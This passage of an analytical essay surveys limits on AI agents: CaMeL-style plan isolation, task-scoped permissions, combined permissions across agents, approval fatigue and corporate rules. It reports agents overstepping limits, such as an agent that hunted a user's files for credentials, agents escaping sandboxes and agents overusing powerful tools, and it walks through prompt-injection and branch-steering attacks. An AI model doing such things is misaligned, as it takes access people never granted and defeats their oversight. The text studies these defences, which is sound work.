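Suppose a stranger posts a message in the channel, telling the agent to send out the salary file. Even if the message completely fools the quarantined model, that model can only return an address, and no step in the program sends a file, so the separation blocks this attack.

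The stranger might instead post a false address for Bob. The program would then run as planned and send the message to the wrong person. Preventing this requires a policy, such as one that refuses any recipient whose address came from an untrusted source. But Bob's real address comes from the same channel, so the policy would also stop the program from sending the message to him unless the user confirmed the address.

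Nikolaou and colleagues add a check before the program runs. Their software converts the program into a diagram with a finite number of states and tests rules such as this one:

AG(send message → recipient trusted)

A means "on every path through the program" and G means "at every point", so the rule is that the agent never sends a message to an untrusted recipient. If a path breaks the rule, the software returns that path to the planner, which tries to repair the program. The check amounts to testing every combination, which is impossible for an unconstrained agent but easy for a three-step program. The software assumes that loops could stop or continue at any point, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan. It can also check that something eventually happens, such as the agent closing every ticket it opens. CaMeL can't express such a rule naturally because its policies apply to one call at a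 time.

### What CaMeL costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as blocking nearly all the attacks in the AgentDojo tests while completing about as many tasks as an undefended agent, but later measurements are less favourable.

*SecureClaw* (2026) compares CaMeL with a newer defence, also called SecureClaw, on the same tests. None of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, which lets the agent look at each result before choosing the next step, completed 59 and still stopped most attacks. SecureClaw's developers ran the comparison and had to adapt CaMeL's software to their set-up, so the results may understate what CaMeL can do.

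In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 112 professional tasks that several agents carried out together. Running every agent under CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Before the test, they rewrote every tool's description to specify the form of its output, which CaMeL needs because its planner must write code to handle results it never sees.

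Performance drops mainly because the planner cannot see what the agent encounters, and it drops most in varied environments. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner has to prepare for a cookie banner, a missing window or a failed click without knowing whether any of them will occur. Plans for AgentDojo tasks averaged 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 branches, while plans for screen tasks averaged 41.1 and 39.7. About half the steps in a plan never ran. The adapted agents kept at most 57 percent of the performance of leading models working without the restriction.

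CaMeL reduces the combinatorial growth that testers face but shifts some of it to the planner. A plan that checks ten yes-or-no facts needs 1,024 endings if every combination of answers leads to a different one. Real plans are far smaller because branches rejoin and because one routine for closing a cookie banner works on most sites. Foerster and colleagues wrote such routines into the planner's standing instructions once, so it didn't have to work them out again for each task.

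More branches in a plan also give an attacker more opportunities to influence what the agent does. In an attack that Foerster and colleagues call *branch steering*, an advertisement imitates a cookie banner, and the agent clicks on it because its plan includes closing such banners. The attacker can influence which of the plan's existing steps the agent takes but can't add new ones.

Other tasks, including much office work, are impossible to plan in advance. If the user tells the office assistant to do whatever the boss's latest email asks, the steps are in the email, which the planner isn't allowed to read.

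CaMeL's drawbacks seem to shrink as models improve, though Peters-Gill and colleagues found some exceptions. Its benefit may be shrinking too. Without CaMeL, their attacks succeeded 36.1 percent of the time against GPT-4.1 and never in 949 attempts against GPT-5.5. But they reused existing attacks, and CAISI had far greater success with attacks developed for a particular model. This suggests that resisting familiar attacks is weak evidence that a model will resist new ones. CaMeL protects the plan regardless of which attack is used.

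### Permissions for each task

Most agents receive far broader access than any one task requires. According to *PRISM* (2026), developers commonly grant every available tool once, at the start of a session. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives an example from GitHub, where programmers store code. One common type of access token lets an agent use about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every code repository that the user can reach. *AC4A* (2026) describes the same problem with calendars, where a user who wants an agent to add one event must also let it read and alter every other event.

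AC4A lets an application arrange its contents in a hierarchy, like files in folders, so that the user can grant an agent access to one part. The user might allow the office assistant to create events on Friday afternoon and do nothing else. The system works both for agents that use a browser and for agents that call tools directly.

PRISM chooses an agent's permissions automatically. It analyzes records of past tasks and groups them into roles, each with only the privileges its tasks need. Before the agent starts a new task, a separate component assigns it a role based on the task's description. In tests, the average role had 78.3 percent fewer permissions than full access, and agents completed 78.2 percent of their tasks. The "blast radius", or how much a hijacked agent could affect, fell from 100 to 15.9 percent.

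By a rough calculation, such a cut leaves far fewer tool combinations to test. An agent with 40 tools has 780 pairs of tools and about 102 million possible five-step sequences. Cutting 78 percent of the tools leaves nine, with 36 pairs and 59,049 sequences. Ten roles of this size would have about 590,000 sequences in total, less than 1 percent of the original number. Having fewer tools also makes goals easier to specify, since a role without a mail tool needs no rules about courtesy in emails.

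However, an agent can be given too little access or too much. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites a test in which leading models, asked to work out a task's permissions in advance, withheld access that the task needed and granted access that it didn't. Users will get annoyed with a system that refuses too much and switch it off, so *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends judging these systems by wrong refusals and the burden on users as well as by the attacks they stop.

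### Limits that ignore motives

Anthropic distinguishes four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may be too eager to finish the task, it may misunderstand the situation, someone may have planted instructions in what it reads, or it may have a harmful goal of its own. Training would have to deal with each of these differently, but blocking the action works in all four cases.

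A limit on an agent's tools also doesn't depend on what the agent believes about its situation. An agent that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over, but developers can withhold the same tool both in the test and in use. An effective restriction rules out a bad plan altogether, whereas a quantilizer only makes it rare. If an agent must choose from a fixed list of approved plans, it has only finitely many policies, and Skalse and colleagues proved that an imperfect proxy can be safe in that case.

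These advantages are the strongest reason to doubt premise 5, but they hold only to the extent that the stated limits match what the agent can actually do.

### Harmless permissions that combine

Suppose one agent can read the finance team's mail, another can post on the company's website, and the two can message each other. Neither can publish the mail alone, so a reviewer who checked each agent's permissions separately would approve both. Parisel (2026) argues in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* that least privilege is insufficient for agents because permissions combine in this way.

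Parisel's alternative links two agents if they can communicate, or if one can write something that the other reads, provided that their permissions also span enough of the organisation. The span between two different resources is

F × 2<sup>−(2D + 1)</sup>

D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, counting the whole company as zero. F runs from 1 to 2 and is higher for sensitive material. If only the whole company contains both the finance mail and the website, the span is between 0.5 and 1. Two resources in the same department have a span of at most 0.25, so a threshold of 0.5 identifies links that cross departments. Parisel then defines an agent's *effective autonomy* to include everything that its linked neighbours can do, and their neighbours in turn.

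The score ranks arrangements that deserve attention, but it doesn't show that any agent will exploit them. Someone also has to choose the threshold. The work grows with the number of pairs, so a company with 40 agents has 780 pairs to examine.

Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated an attack of this kind on three agents that each ran CaMeL. The user asked the agents to summarize the job applicants in a database and send the summary to Julie on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address. The agent that read the database and the agent that coordinated the work both treated this text as untrusted. But the coordinator included the summary in its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent trusted requests from the coordinator, so it added the email to its plan.

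They proved that, under mild assumptions, this weakness exists whenever such a system has at least two agents and one tool that returns untrusted text. Their remedy gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and uses software to keep untrusted text out of the instruction channel. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time with no defence, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent and never with the separate channels. The separate channels lowered the share of the professional tasks completed by another 3.2 percentage points on average, and by 0.85 points for the two strongest models. So one rule about passing on data covered every pair of agents, which is evidence against premise 4 in a case where permissions do combine.

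### Affordances that nobody listed

An allowlist can include only actions that someone has thought of. The office assistant's list might allow it to "read mail" and "browse", which together let it reset a password even though password resets aren't on the list. Similarly, the agents in the Hugging Face incident had permission to use a package repository, and nobody had considered that it could carry messages.

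Some permission rules allow much more than they seem to. A coding agent that is allowed to run Python programs can do nearly anything, because it can write a program that deletes files or sends them elsewhere. Anthropic suspends such rules in auto mode, but concedes that any list of them will be incomplete. It also recorded a case in which an agent hit a login error and searched the user's files for other credentials. Any it found could have given it access that no one had granted.

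Designers can reduce this problem by limiting effects instead of tools. If no data can leave the machine, it doesn't matter whether the agent tries to send it by mail, a browser or a Python program. Isolation blocks all of these routes at once, which makes it valuable but also inconvenient. Anthropic notes that each new ability must be configured separately in a sandbox, and that anything that requires the network breaks the isolation.

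### Approvers who stop reading

Human approval ought to handle the cases that no list covers. But according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests, up from the 93 percent the company reported earlier.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 99 percent of requests if only one in a hundred deserved a refusal. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through a coding session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

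Anthropic's automated check, which uses a language model to review each action, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. The human testers caught only six that the check missed, so using both would have blocked 943, or 89.6 percent.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they were probably less careful than people protecting their own files. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in an agent that interrupts less. An earlier version of the automated check let through 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of these misses, it detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had approved. If the check had an independent 89 percent chance of catching each dangerous command, at least one of ten such commands would get through 69 percent of the time.

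People pay more attention to some requests than to others. Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3 percent of single actions. They may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but the difference suggests that approval works better when an agent asks rarely and about something substantial. Saltzer and Schroeder had already recommended making protection easy enough for people to apply routinely and correctly.

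### The pressure to loosen limits

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) argued that limits of this kind would not last. A *tool AI* only supplies information and leaves decisions and actions to people, while an *agent AI* acts for itself. Gwern expected agents to win commercially because they don't have to wait for a person, and to become more intelligent because a system that can choose actions can also choose what data to learn from, how long to think and when to look something up. Anyone who kept to tools would then fall behind on both counts.

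Much of what has happened since fits the commercial argument. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions now start with permission checks switched off. Anthropic reports that teams using auto mode produce about 25 percent more code changes, although those teams may differ from the rest in other ways. The drop in completed tasks measured for CaMeL suggests how strong the commercial incentive could be. If an unrestricted agent completes 80 percent of a customer's tasks and a restricted one completes 13.4 points fewer, the customer would choose the restricted agent only if they valued the added security more than the loss of about one in six of the tasks the unrestricted agent finishes.

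But looser limits don't always reduce safety. Auto mode removed most of the human approvals and, in Anthropic's experiment, stopped over six times as many dangerous commands. Companies have also tightened limits, though it took a serious incident for OpenAI to do so. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reduced its agents' standing privileges and restricted their networks, which caused significant costs and delays to its research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

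Gwern's argument about intelligence is also compatible with limiting what an agent can act on. An agent can learn by acting without affecting the real world. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes an "offline world" of stored web pages, in which OpenAI's agents practise with browsers and other tools. Such an agent gets much of the benefit of choosing its own actions, while its designers control what those actions can affect. The difficulty returns when people deploy the trained agent.

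### A proposal against full autonomy

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face (2025) proposed a firmer limit in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They rank systems by how much control people give up. At the lowest level, a model's output doesn't affect what the surrounding program does next. At the highest, the system writes and runs new code without constraints that people have set in advance. They argue that the risks to people, above all to their safety, increase with each level, and that nobody should build systems at the highest level.

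One reply is that the boundary is hard to draw. The office assistant writes and runs code whenever it adds up expenses, and coding agents do so constantly. If a sandbox counts as a constraint set in advance, these agents are allowed, and the proposal amounts to requiring good sandboxes. If it doesn't count, the proposal forbids some of the most useful agents.

A partly autonomous agent is safer than a fully autonomous one only if the people who share control with it exercise that control, but most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command. Mitchell and colleagues could answer that this is a reason to design better oversight, and that people who barely supervise an agent now would be worse off if they could not intervene at all. That seems right for irreversible actions, where even an unreliable check is worth having. For routine actions, the evidence favours automated checks and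 narrow permissions over a person clicking "approve".

### Affordances in official rules

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary code that companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter treats a model's affordances, which include access to tools, as a source of risk separate from its capabilities and its propensities (what it tends to do). The chapter considers the degree of human oversight alongside affordances. Companies that follow the code therefore have to consider what a model is connected to as well as how able it is, but the code sets no general limit on which tools a model may have. OpenAI (2026) has published a framework that explains how its practices align with the code.

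OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets different limits on a model at different stages. During training, when the company knows least about how a model will behave, the model runs in a sandbox with restricted privileges and no live internet access. OpenAI repeatedly has its strongest models try to break out of these environments so that engineers can find the weak points. As staff and then customers begin to use a model, OpenAI widens its access and relies more on the model's alignment and on controls built into the surrounding system. Agents have got past isolation in both tests and training, and the company no longer considers isolation sufficient by itself.

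This sequence makes sense, but it relaxes the limits just as the agent's actions start to matter. It relies on evidence from training to justify the wider access, so it brings back the problems of specification and testing that the limits were supposed to reduce. Help Net Security reports that monitoring also adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity that OpenAI monitors.

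Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, makes least privilege a rule for the model itself. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), a model should use only the access its authorised task requires. It must not expand that access, get round restrictions or continue working after its authorisation ends. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* adds that a model should fail a task rather than break a rule, and that Microsoft accepts a narrower system in exchange for control. But the draft acknowledges that some organisations, such as those in national security or defensive cybersecurity, may need abilities that the ordinary settings don't provide.

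Microsoft had not yet trained any model on the draft when it appeared. Unlike withholding a permission, teaching a model a rule protects people only if the model follows it. Current agents often use more access than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test of 11 agents in 544 situations, in which six agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30 percent of the time. Until agents do better, developers who want them to use fewer privileges will have to withhold the ones they don't need.
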